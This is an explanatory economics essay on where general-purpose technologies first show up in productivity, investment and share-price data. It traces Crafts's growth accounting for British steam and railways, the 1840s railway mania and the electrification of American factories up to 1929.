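# Where a General-Purpose Technology First Shows Up in Economic Data: Supplier Industries, User Industries or the Whole Economy

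## The signals and the levels at which they can appear

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard historical cases, and AI is the current candidate. Such technologies seem to lie behind long periods of growth in living standards, but they are hard to see in their early years. Their effects may appear in the few industries that build the technology, in the many that buy it, or only in the figures for a whole country. They may also appear in share prices years before they appear in output.

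### What makes a technology general-purpose

The usual definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper published as a journal article in 1995. They name three traits. Pervasiveness means that a wide range of industries use the technology as an input because it performs a generic function, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor, or binary logic for the chip. Technical dynamism means that the cost of performing that function keeps falling, which draws in more users. Innovational complementarity means that improvements in the technology and in its uses encourage each other. Better motors make it more profitable for manufacturers to redesign their factories, which in turn makes it more profitable to improve motors. In their example, belts and shafts kept machines close to a central steam engine,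 while small electric motors let owners put each machine wherever the flow of work required it. Much of the gain from electricity came from that rearrangement, in addition to the energy savings.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have each trait in the definition to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in how strongly they show them. In their measurements for the United States, electricity spread more evenly across industries and information technology improved far faster. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, add that economists apply the label in hindsight, to technologies already known to have mattered. This matters little for steam, but hindsight is not yet available for AI, so economists have to look for the traits in current data to judge whether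 it qualifies.

### Three signals at three levels

A general-purpose technology can show up in data on productivity, investment and asset prices. These data exist for the supplier industries, which make the technology or its direct inputs; the user industries, which buy it to make something else; and the economy as a whole.

| | Supplier industries | User industries | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
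| Productivity | Efficiency of engine builders, power stations, chip makers | Efficiency of textile mills, shops, banks | National productivity |
| Investment | New engine works, power stations, chip plants, data centres | Purchases of engines, motors, computers, software | Investment as a share of GDP |
| Asset prices | Shares of firms that make the technology | Shares of firms that buy it | Broad share indexes, government bond yields |

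Which cell a signal falls in depends partly on bookkeeping. If a bank buys a server, it records an investment, but if it rents the same computing power by the month, it records a purchased service and the data centre's owner records the investment. A shift from buying to renting therefore moves the investment signal from users to suppliers even if the bank's work does not change. The American productivity accounts have no separate line for AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which now calls AI "super intelligence", explains in *Productivity and Super Intelligence* that it captures the technology implicitly, through its measure of the software firms use. It also suggests looking at computing equipment, purchased services and energy.

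### Productivity and its parts

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment or because firms get more out of the equipment and workers they already have, and growth accounting is the method for telling these apart. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, sets out the derivation, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. Let output Q depend on capital K and labour L through Q = A × F(K, L), where A stands for efficiency. Assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that each input earns what it adds to output. Then

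growth of Q = (capital's share of income × growth of K) + (labour's share × growth of L) + growth of A.

The two shares add up to one, so subtracting the growth of L from both sides gives

growth of Q/L = (capital's share × growth of K/L) + growth of A.

The term in brackets is capital deepening. The growth of A is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians calculate its growth as what remains after subtracting the other terms, so it also includes any errors in those terms. Hulten recalls that the economist Moses Abramovitz called it "a measure of our ignorance."

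Labour productivity in American private business outside farming rose 2.2 percent in 2025, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital per hour grew 2.3 percent and contributed 0.9 percentage points, which implies that capital's share of costs was about two-fifths. A shift towards more skilled workers contributed 0.4 points and total factor productivity contributed 0.8. The contributions don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

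When a shop buys better tills, its output per hour rises through capital deepening. Its TFP rises only if it gets more out of the tills than their cost would predict, for instance by reorganising its stockrooms around the sales data. Improvements in making tills count as the till maker's TFP. User TFP is thus the closest measure in the accounts to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's complementary inventions, and users' labour productivity can boom with little growth in it. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) shows that labour productivity in the information industry (publishing, telecommunications, data processing and the like) rose 5.3 percent in 2024, with additional capital contributing 3.1 points and TFP 0.8. In retailing it rose 7.6 percent, with TFP contributing 6.0 points.

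Capital deepening is partly a product of technology, because greater efficiency raises output and some of the extra output becomes new machines. *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978) reports that correcting for this in American data for 1948 to 1966 raised the share of growth explained by productivity from 34 percent to nearly 64 percent.

### From industries to the nation

The same 1978 paper contains the result that links the levels. Industries cannot simply be averaged, since they sell to one another: the value of a chip is already inside the price of the car that contains it, and GDP counts only the car. Evsey Domar had proposed a set of weights in 1961, and Hulten proved that they are the right ones for an economy in competitive equilibrium:

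national TFP growth = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's gross output ÷ GDP) × industry's TFP growth.

The fraction is the industry's Domar weight. The weights normally add up to more than one because gross output includes sales to other industries. The excess over one accounts for the gains to industries that buy from other industries. For example, when steelmakers become more efficient, there is more steel for final buyers and also for car makers, who can then build more cars with the same labour.

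The theorem implies that a large productivity gain in a small supplier industry and a small gain across many user industries can raise national TFP growth by about the same amount. Suppose a supplier industry has gross output worth 2 percent of GDP, and its TFP growth jumps from 5 to 25 percent a year. National TFP growth rises by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose instead that TFP growth stays the same among suppliers but rises by 0.7 points in each of a broad set of user industries, whose combined gross output is worth 60 percent of GDP. National TFP growth rises by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 points.

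The supplier's jump would be obvious, but the users' gain would be nearly invisible in any one industry. Across the 21 major American industries that BLS tracks, TFP growth in 2024 ranged from −1.6 percent in utilities to 6.0 percent in retailing, and retailing's own average over 2019 to 2024 was only 1.4 percent. Another 0.7 points would look like ordinary variation against swings of that size. The national gain would also be hard to detect quickly, since American TFP growth outside farming fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. An extra 0.4 points a year becomes plain only as it accumulates, to about 4 percent more output after a decade.

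The theorem credits productivity growth to the industry where it originates, which Hulten himself distinguishes from the effect on the industries that benefit. It also describes the effect on output at the moment of impact. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) finds that Domar weights become steadily less informative in the years after a productivity change. The effect then depends on whether the industry makes things that others invest in. Productivity gains in construction keep raising output for years because so many industries put up buildings, while the effect of gains in restaurants and hotels fades almost at once. Engine builders and chip makers also sell equipment that lasts, so a small Domar weight probably understates their effect on GDP over several years.

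### Yeast and mushrooms

Arnold Harberger in effect named the two invented cases in his 1998 presidential address to the American Economic Association. Yeast makes bread rise evenly, while mushrooms pop up overnight in places that are hard to predict. Harberger argued that yeast would fit very broad causes, such as growth in a society's whole stock of knowledge, and that mushrooms fit cost reductions with "1001 different causes", in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Arnold Harberger Is Growth Yeast or Mushrooms* (2016). He leaned towards mushrooms. According to *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, by Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio, the evidence in his address was that a small number of industries accounted for most of the fall in real costs.

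Wirkierman (2014) describes a simple chart that separates the patterns. It ranks industries from fastest to slowest TFP growth and plots their cumulative contribution to the national total against their cumulative share of value added. The curve is nearly straight if growth is even across industries, but if growth is concentrated in a few, it rises steeply at the left and then flattens or falls. The supplier case above would produce a steep curve and the user case a gentle one, though both would end at about the same height.

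Mushrooms are not always suppliers. Retailing, which makes no computers, was the tallest mushroom in the American figures for 2024. The pattern can also differ from one signal to another. Inklaar (2007), in *Of Yeast and Mushrooms*, drew such charts for seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003 and found that investment in computing and communications equipment was fairly yeasty. Purchases of a technology may therefore be spread evenly across its users while the TFP gains are concentrated in a few industries.

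### What the price index does

All of these figures depend on a measure of real output, which statisticians usually calculate by dividing the value of sales by a price index, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the BLS handbook chapter on the agency's methods. When an industry's product keeps improving, the choice of index can determine how much its real output appears to grow.

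Suppose a firm sells 1,000 servers a year at $10,000 each. The next year it sells the same number at the same price, with the same staff, plant and materials, but each server does 25 percent more computing. A price index that compares only sticker prices shows no change, so measured real output is flat and TFP growth is zero. A quality-adjusted index counts the extra computing as extra output. The amount of computing that used to cost $10,000 now costs $8,000, so the index falls 20 percent, and the same $10 million of revenue represents 25 percent more real output. Because inputs are unchanged, TFP growth is also 25 percent. The adjustment is usually made with the hedonic method, which uses regression to estimate a price for each characteristic, such as processor speed or storage.

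The adjustment also changes the users' figures, in the opposite direction. If the firm sold its product entirely to other domestic industries as a component, those industries would appear to be using 25 percent more of it to make the same goods, and their TFP would fall. In Hulten's sum, the supplier's gain and the users' loss would cancel exactly, leaving the total unchanged. If the product is finished equipment, the adjustment does raise real investment and therefore GDP, and the larger capital stock then counts as an input for the users in later years.

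Differences in price measurement are a serious problem for comparisons across centuries. Edquist and Henrekson found that prices of steam engines and electric motors fell steeply, but they found no persuasive evidence of fast productivity growth in the industries that made them. Makers of computing and communications equipment, by contrast, ranked highest for productivity growth in all six countries studied. One explanation they offer is that only the modern industry has hedonic price indexes. A later re-pricing of Swedish electric motors tested this explanation. Until the question is settled, slow measured productivity growth in a nineteenth-century supplier industry is weak evidence that little was happening there.

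### Looking back and looking ahead

Productivity figures arrive late and change after publication. BLS published its detailed TFP figures for American manufacturing in 2023 only on 24 June 2026. It first put TFP growth in private business in 2024 at 1.3 percent, raised it to 1.5 percent nine months later, and put it at 1.6 percent in the release of March 2026. The total revision is 0.3 points, compared with the 0.4 points that the invented supplier boom would add. Early figures can also be too low because firms spend heavily on reorganisation and training that the accounts do not record as investment, an effect known as the productivity J-curve.

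Investment moves sooner, since firms must build a power station or a data centre before anyone can use it. Asset prices can move before construction starts. A share is a claim on future profits, and in the simplest textbook formula its price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between investors' required return and the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $5, a required return of 8 percent and expected growth of 3 percent, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $100. If investors come to expect 4 percent growth, it is worth $125 that same day.

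Share prices respond quickly, but they are an imperfect measure of a technology's effect. They follow profits, so an industry that competes hard and passes its savings on to customers can become much more productive without its share prices rising. Investors may also be wrong about the 4 percent. And the same jump to $125 would occur if the return they required fell from 8 to 7 percent, even if nobody's opinion of the technology changed.

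## Steam engines and railways in Britain

Steam is the earliest general-purpose technology with usable economic data, and the best of that data is British. The stationary engine, which drove pumps and mill machinery, took more than a century to have much effect on national productivity. The railway spread faster, and in the 1840s it set off a boom and then a crash in share prices. Most of the productivity gain from railways came after the crash.

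### From Newcomen's engine to the high-pressure boiler

Thomas Newcomen introduced the first widely used steam engine in 1712. It burned so much coal that few people outside mining wanted one. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769. It condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the main cylinder could stay hot and the engine needed less coal. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), work that took 30 lb of coal in a Newcomen engine took 12.5 lb in a Watt engine. High-pressure engines brought this down to 5 lb by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 lb by the early twentieth.

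Watt's engine made steam usable in factories, but for decades most mill owners had little reason to buy one because water power was cheaper. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water. Steam matched water only in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the nation's capital. Engineers knew by then that higher pressure saved coal. Arthur Woolf had pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where fuel was expensive for the tin mines, but these engines were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s.

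After that, steam spread quickly. Horsepower reached about 2 million in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. In a typical Lancashire mill the yearly cost of one horsepower, counting coal, labour, interest and wear, was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830. It then fell to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

### How Crafts measures steam's contribution

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam, using a form of growth accounting that economists had developed to study computers. This method splits a technology's contribution into capital deepening and total factor productivity (TFP).

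To estimate the contribution of capital deepening, he multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that owners earned from their engines. Between 1850 and 1870, horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year and the income share was 1.2 percent, so the contribution was 0.052 × 1.2, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

TFP was harder to estimate because nobody kept proper accounts of the inputs and outputs of steam power, so Crafts worked from costs. If input prices stay the same, a producer whose unit costs fall 2 percent a year must be getting about 2 percent more out of its inputs each year. This let him use social savings, a measure that Robert Fogel made famous in 1964 with a study of American railways. The social saving of a technology is the extra cost of supplying the same output by the older method.

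His calculation for 1870 to 1910 illustrates the method. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. British industry used 9.659 million horsepower in 1910, so at the 1870 price the same power would have cost another £37.7 million (£3.90 × 9.659 million). That was 1.84 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years. The method tends to overstate the gain, because mill owners would have bought less power at the old price.

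For railways, Crafts multiplied existing estimates of TFP growth by the Domar weight, which is railway receipts as a share of GDP. For 1850–70, this gives 3.5 percent × 0.04 = 0.14 percentage points.

The version he published in 2004 added steamships. Edquist and Henrekson reproduce its results, which are in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year:

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
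|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| *of which capital deepening* | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| *of which TFP* | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The figure of zero TFP growth for 1800–30 is partly an assumption. Costs in the textile districts rose slightly after adjusting for the general fall in prices, while Cornish engineers were making real progress. Crafts put the true rate of TFP growth in steam power somewhere between −0.6 and 1.2 percent a year, and found that no value in that range would change his main conclusions.

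In Crafts's national accounts, GDP grew 2.4 percent a year in 1831–73 and the workforce about 1.25 percent, so output per worker grew about 1.15 percent. Steam's peak contribution would then be roughly a third of that growth. (Edquist and Henrekson give 1.65 percent for labour productivity growth in the same period, but they subtracted labour's contribution to GDP growth, 0.75 points, instead of workforce growth.) Before 1830 steam contributed next to nothing. The lag before it contributed substantially was about eighty years from Watt's patent and some 140 from Newcomen's engine, though Edquist and Henrekson put it at only 20 to 40 years counting from high-pressure engines.

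### Would the money have gone elsewhere?

Alexander Field, another economic historian, objects that this method gives steam too much credit. Without steam engines, British savers would have invested in canals, water wheels and other slightly inferior equipment, which would also have raised output per worker. Most of the growth from capital deepening in the table would therefore have happened anyway.

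Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, had already set out the difference between social savings and growth accounting. Social savings correspond to the TFP part of growth accounting. They leave out railway capital because it earned a normal profit, which it could have earned in some other use. Growth accounting includes that capital, which assumes that without the invention nobody would have built anything in its place. Crafts thought that many economists would want an answer between the two, because investment on the scale of the railways could hardly have gone into other projects without lowering their return.

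Accepting Field's objection in full leaves only the last row of the table. Steam's contribution in 1830–50 then drops from 0.20 to 0.04 points, because nearly all of it was railway building. The contributions in the later periods halve, to 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 after 1870. The objection therefore makes the gain much smaller but doesn't change its timing, or if anything makes it later.

Edquist and Henrekson report the opposite complaint from Alessandro Nuvolari and Carolina Castaldi. If steam prompted mill owners and ironmasters to invent better machines or organise work differently, those gains also belong to steam, but neither growth accounting nor social savings can capture them. This gap is serious because such complementary inventions are supposed to define a general-purpose technology.

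There is decent evidence that the missing gains were small before 1850. G. N. von Tunzelmann, who studied steam in the textile industry, found that inventors had developed all the famous spinning and weaving advances for other forms of power. G. R. Hawke, who studied railways, concluded that they had little effect on where firms located, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. Spillovers to users would also show up in national TFP, but by Crafts's figures it grew only 0.3 percent a year in 1780–1831, and that included gains from all sources, among them the new cotton machinery.

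After 1850 the objection is much stronger. The Corliss engine, which British firms first installed in 1861, delivered smooth, continuous power and may have made larger factories and denser industrial towns worthwhile. Steamships cut the cost of trade and let countries specialise. National TFP growth was about 0.75 percent a year in 1831–73, and steam's own TFP contributed only 0.21 percentage points a year in 1850–70. Some of the remaining half a point could be a spillover from steam, but nobody has measured how much. Crafts thought that adding spillovers would strengthen his finding that steam mattered most after 1850.

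### Engine makers and their customers

The supplier industry here was engine building, whose output stayed below 1 percent of the national total throughout 1760–1860. In his 2002 paper, Crafts weighted the industry by its sales, at 0.3 percent of output in 1830–60, and assumed TFP growth of 3.4 percent a year, which gives a contribution of 0.01 percentage points to national growth. Even with a 1 percent share of output, engine builders would have needed TFP growth of 10 percent a year to add 0.1 points.

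Engine prices suggest that engine makers' productivity grew faster than any direct record shows. The capital cost of an engine fell from £60 per horsepower in 1830 to £37 in 1850 and £15 in 1910. Earlier prices are misleading because they are not adjusted for quality. A Newcomen engine cost £42 per horsepower in 1760, and a Watt engine cost £56 in 1800. Some of the rise was general inflation, and the prices do not reflect Watt's improvements, which cut engines' coal consumption by more than half over the same decades. Engine owners received that gain through smaller coal bills.

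Steam use was concentrated in a few industries. Mining, textiles and metal manufacture had 82 percent of the engines in British industry in 1800, 88 percent of the horsepower in 1870 and 71 percent in 1907. Farming, and services other than transport, hardly used steam. This narrow use fits poorly with the label "general-purpose". Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, argue that steam took more than a century and a half to become a general-purpose technology, and that it spread too gradually to cause the sudden accelerations that theory predicts.

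Some of the industries that used steam heavily also had fast productivity growth. In Knick Harley's estimates for 1780–1860, TFP grew 1.9 percent a year in cotton, 1.3 percent in worsted cloth and 0.9 percent in iron, against 0.02 percent in the large part of the economy outside textiles, metals, transport and farming. Harberger called industries that grow much faster than the rest "mushrooms". Cotton's boom began too early for steam to be its main cause. Water was still the cheaper source of power for most of the textile industry until the 1830s, well into the boom, and the machines that made cotton productive did not depend on steam. An industry can therefore be an early, heavy user of a new technology and have fast productivity growth for mostly unrelated reasons.

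Later in the century, steam contributed more to industrial productivity growth even as that growth slowed. Crafts recalculated steam's capital deepening for industry alone and found that it added 0.04 percentage points a year to industrial labour productivity growth in 1800–30, 0.11 in 1830–70 and 0.20 in 1870–1910. Growth in industrial output per worker fell from 1.5 percent a year in 1830–70 to 0.8 percent in 1870–1910. Anyone judging steam by industry-wide productivity growth would therefore have thought its influence was fading when it was strongest.

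### The railway share boom

Railways used steam engines without making them, so they count as a user industry, though an unusual one that had to build a network before it could sell anything. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830. A first wave of speculation followed in the mid-1830s, when Parliament authorised 59 new railways with about £36 million of capital. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that episode as huge, wildly speculative and, in the end, profitable for investors.

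The second wave started from real improvements in the business. Between 1843 and 1846 the ten largest railways cut fares, and their third-class traffic nearly tripled. Their receipts from passengers and from goods each rose by more than 40 percent, while their mileage rose only 25 percent. Share prices rose even faster. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) gives an index of established railways that rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845, while an index of other large companies reached only 1,158. The index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner 2012), which includes the new companies, rose more steeply and peaked on the same day at 1,984.

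Promoters needed an Act of Parliament for each line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Its records therefore show what companies planned to build, year by year. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives the mileage authorised, and Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, the mileage in service and what it earned:

| | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile in service |
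|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Promoters told investors that a mile of railway would cost about £20,000. At that price, the lines authorised in 1846 alone would have cost about £91 million, or about a sixth of 1850 GDP of £523 million. Companies never built all of them. Actual spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 8 percent of GDP and close to the whole government budget of about £50 million. Private individuals provided almost all of the money.

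Spending peaked two years after share prices because of how companies raised the money. A subscriber paid a 10 percent deposit and took on a legal duty to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, once Parliament had approved the line. People who subscribed in the enthusiasm of 1845 therefore owed payments in 1846, 1847 and later. By then a bad harvest and a financial crisis had hit the economy, and share prices were falling. Companies kept building because a finished line would at least earn a small return on the money already spent.

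Shares in established railways lost 18 percent by the end of November 1845, held steady through 1846 and then declined for several years. Campbell and Turner's index bottomed out at 673 in April 1850, a third of its peak. Many contemporaries blamed fraud, above all that of George Hudson, a railway chairman who falsified accounts. Odlyzko accepts that there was plenty of fraud but traces the losses to over-expansion. New lines cost 50 to 100 percent more than promised and took in perhaps £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, when investors had counted on at least £2,000. One group of promoters planned 87 miles in East Anglia at under £9,000 a mile but built 68 miles at over £18,000. In 1855 those lines were still earning only about two-thirds of the forecast revenue per mile. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest companies increased their receipts by 44 percent, but their mileage rose 110 percent,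 so dividends per share fell even though the public was using railways more than ever.

### Were investors irrational?

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls the railway boom of the 1840s a "collective hallucination" and thinks it shows convincingly that markets can be inefficient. He argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand for rail travel could not support the planned network, and ignored them for years. This was partly because sceptics had attacked the first railway boom, in the 1830s, as a swindle, and its lines had then done well, so later warnings carried less weight.

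The finance researchers Gareth Campbell and John Turner dispute the usual view that railway investors were gullible amateurs. They used lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen, who are often portrayed as naive investors, supplied 1.2 percent of the capital, while merchants alone supplied 31 percent. Railway directors and promoters, who might have been exploiting outsiders, did no better with their own money than other experienced investors. However, the 1846 list covers only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, so it leaves out the small investors who came in at the peak. The findings also don't really contradict Odlyzko, who counts Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill among the deluded investors, because experienced people can share a mistake.

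Campbell's work on prices is a more direct challenge. For each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850, he compared railways with other companies to test whether railway shares cost more than their dividends and risk justified. Railways look overpriced in 80 of those weeks if the comparison ignores future dividend growth, but the overpricing disappears once it includes the growth that actually followed over the next several years. Dividends on established lines rose from 4.3 percent of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.2 percent in July 1847, and share prices had moved almost two years ahead of them. The first version of the study, *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell 2010), presented this as evidence against Odlyzko and concluded that there was no bubble in the economist's sense of a price detached from fundamentals. In a revision two months later, Campbell granted that poor long-term foresight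 might itself count as a failure of rationality. By 2012 he was describing investors as showing "myopic rationality", meaning that they priced railways consistently with other shares, given forecasts that were good for a few years and bad after that.

By then both sides accepted that investors had misjudged the long run, but they differed over whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko has the stronger case. Most of a share's value comes from dividends in the distant future. In the earlier example, with an 8 percent required return and 3 percent dividend growth, the first five years of dividends make up only about a fifth of the value. An investor who forecasts those years well and the rest badly can still be badly wrong about the price, and dividends had fallen to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850. Campbell's main test also covers only railways that were already running in 1843, whereas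 the worst forecasts concerned lines that did not yet exist. In Campbell's favour, the harvest failure and the financial crisis were hard to foresee, and few investors in 1845 could have predicted how many of the planned lines Parliament would approve. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, also found little support for a model by Pástor and Veronesi in which prices fall because wide adoption makes a technology's risks harder to avoid.

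Total factor productivity (TFP) in railways grew 1.9 percent a year in 1830–50, when companies were mostly laying track, and 3.5 percent a year in 1850–70, when they were learning to use it. The contribution of railway TFP to national productivity growth rose from 0.02 to 0.14 percentage points a year. Better engines, brakes and signals allowed heavier and more frequent trains, and train mileage rose from about 60 million a year in the early 1850s to 200 million by the mid-1870s. Shareholders had seen little benefit by 1855, when the *Economist* praised the railways as engineering but called them "great failures" as business.

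## Electric power in factories, 1882 to 1929

Electric power took about forty years to have much effect on productivity in American factories, whereas steam took more than a century to have much effect on British productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first drove machinery with it a year later, but American manufacturing productivity rose only slowly until after the First World War. It grew faster between 1919 and 1929 than in any of the previous three decades.

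### The spread of electric motors

Edquist and Henrekson give two series for the share of factory horsepower that came from electricity. One counts all motors, and the other leaves out motors that ran on electricity from the factory's own generator. The last column is the yearly growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing over the period that followed.

| | All motors | Motors on purchased electricity | TFP growth afterwards |
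|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 2% | 0.7% (to 1909) |
| 1909 | 21% | 9% | 0.3% (to 1919) |
| 1919 | 50% | 32% | 5.1% (to 1929) |
| 1929 | 75% | 53% | 2.6% (to 1941) |

The two series differ so much because early adopters often had to generate their own electricity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reports that factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent.

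### From one shaft to many motors

Before electricity, most factories ran on a single large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

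Manufacturers replaced this system in stages. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This made sense for small users and for mills that could bring in cheap water power by wire, but a large plant could still run its machines more cheaply on steam.

In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and place a shop wherever it was convenient. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive from a central shaft.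 Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent.

The last stage was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. It looked extravagant because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest job. A shared motor only had to cover the average load, since the machines in a group rarely all worked at full load together. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, even though roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting.

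Energy savings could not have justified all this. Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so a 25 percent fuel saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, told fellow engineers that he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. The benefits came from removing the shafts, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor, workers could carry power tools to a large workpiece, and the rooms were lighter and cleaner. Machines also ran at steadier speeds because belts no longer slipped.

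F. B. Crocker, a professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose 20 or 30 percent after factories adopted electric power, with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. All of that gain would be growth in total factor productivity, but the manufacturers who reported to engineering societies were enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

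Engineers knew all this in 1901, but national figures show little effect for another two decades, partly because toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to take a motor. The cheapest and simplest motors also ran on alternating current at a nearly fixed speed, which became acceptable only as factories bought more specialised machines that did one job at roughly one speed.

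The electricity supply also had to improve. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to build and run, and alternating current let them serve distant customers. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. Many small manufacturers who had rented floor space with power from the landlord's drive shaft could now buy their own electricity. Some utilities also provided engineering services. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent customers motors and installed them free.

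The economic historian Paul David puts most weight on the old factories. A steam-driven mill that still worked was worth keeping, since its owner had already paid for it and a replacement would have to earn back its whole cost. Owners therefore added motors to existing buildings, which saved some fuel but kept the old layout. The larger gains needed a new building, ideally a single-storey one in which work could flow in a line. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that such buildings went up in large numbers only in the favourable investment climate of the 1920s. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric thought it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing the details of the plant.

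British experience fits the same explanation, since the industries with the most developed steam power were among the slowest to switch to electricity. Electricity drove 18 percent of the machinery in British cotton mills in 1924, while American mills had reached 53 percent by 1919.

David also proposed that productivity growth picked up only once about half of factory drive was electric. The series for all motors fits this well, since it reached half in 1919. Edquist and Henrekson test the idea with the narrower series and count the result as support, but that series reached half only in about 1927, eight years after the surge began. The wider series is the better guide because a motor allows the same factory layout wherever its current comes from.

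### Users, equipment makers and power stations

Devine's indexes show that manufacturing output rose 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell 5 percent and the capital stock grew only 8 percent. Output per unit of capital rose by half over the decade, after halving over the previous forty years. Labour productivity grew about 5.5 percent a year, and TFP accounted for 5.1 points of that, so capital deepening contributed very little. By contrast, capital deepening provided about half of steam's contribution to labour productivity growth in Britain after 1850.

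TFP in the industry that made electrical machinery grew 3.5 percent a year, which ranked fifteenth among the twenty manufacturing industries in Edquist and Henrekson's table. The fastest growth was in petroleum and coal products (8.2 percent), transportation equipment (8.1), rubber (7.4) and chemicals (7.2). Three of these four industries made cars, or the fuel and tyres for them. The internal combustion engine was spreading at the same time as the electric motor, and Edquist and Henrekson left it out of their study partly for that reason. Some of the apparent effect of electricity may therefore be due to the car.

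Power stations are also suppliers, and their efficiency was improving long before electricity's effect showed up in factory statistics. They burned 7.3 lb of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1902, 3.4 lb in 1917 and 1.5 lb in 1932. This improvement averaged about 5 percent a year over the thirty years, and it was well under way while manufacturing TFP was growing less than 1 percent a year. Coal is only one of a power station's inputs, so the 5 percent is not a TFP figure.

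The surge was large enough to show in national figures. TFP growth in private business outside farming rose from 1.1 percent a year in 1901–19 to 2.0 percent a year in 1919–29. Manufacturing accounted for nearly all of the acceleration in labour productivity.

### How much of the surge was electricity?

David tested the link in 15 manufacturing industries by comparing the rise in each one's productivity growth from 1909–19 to 1919–29 with the growth in its capacity of secondary motors, which ran on the factory's own electricity. The growth in motors accounted for about a quarter of the variation among industries. That is a correlation of about 0.5, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance with 15 observations, though Edquist and Henrekson still found a significant link when they repeated the test with other productivity estimates. The direction of cause is also uncertain,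 because an industry that is growing fast for other reasons builds new factories and fills them with motors.

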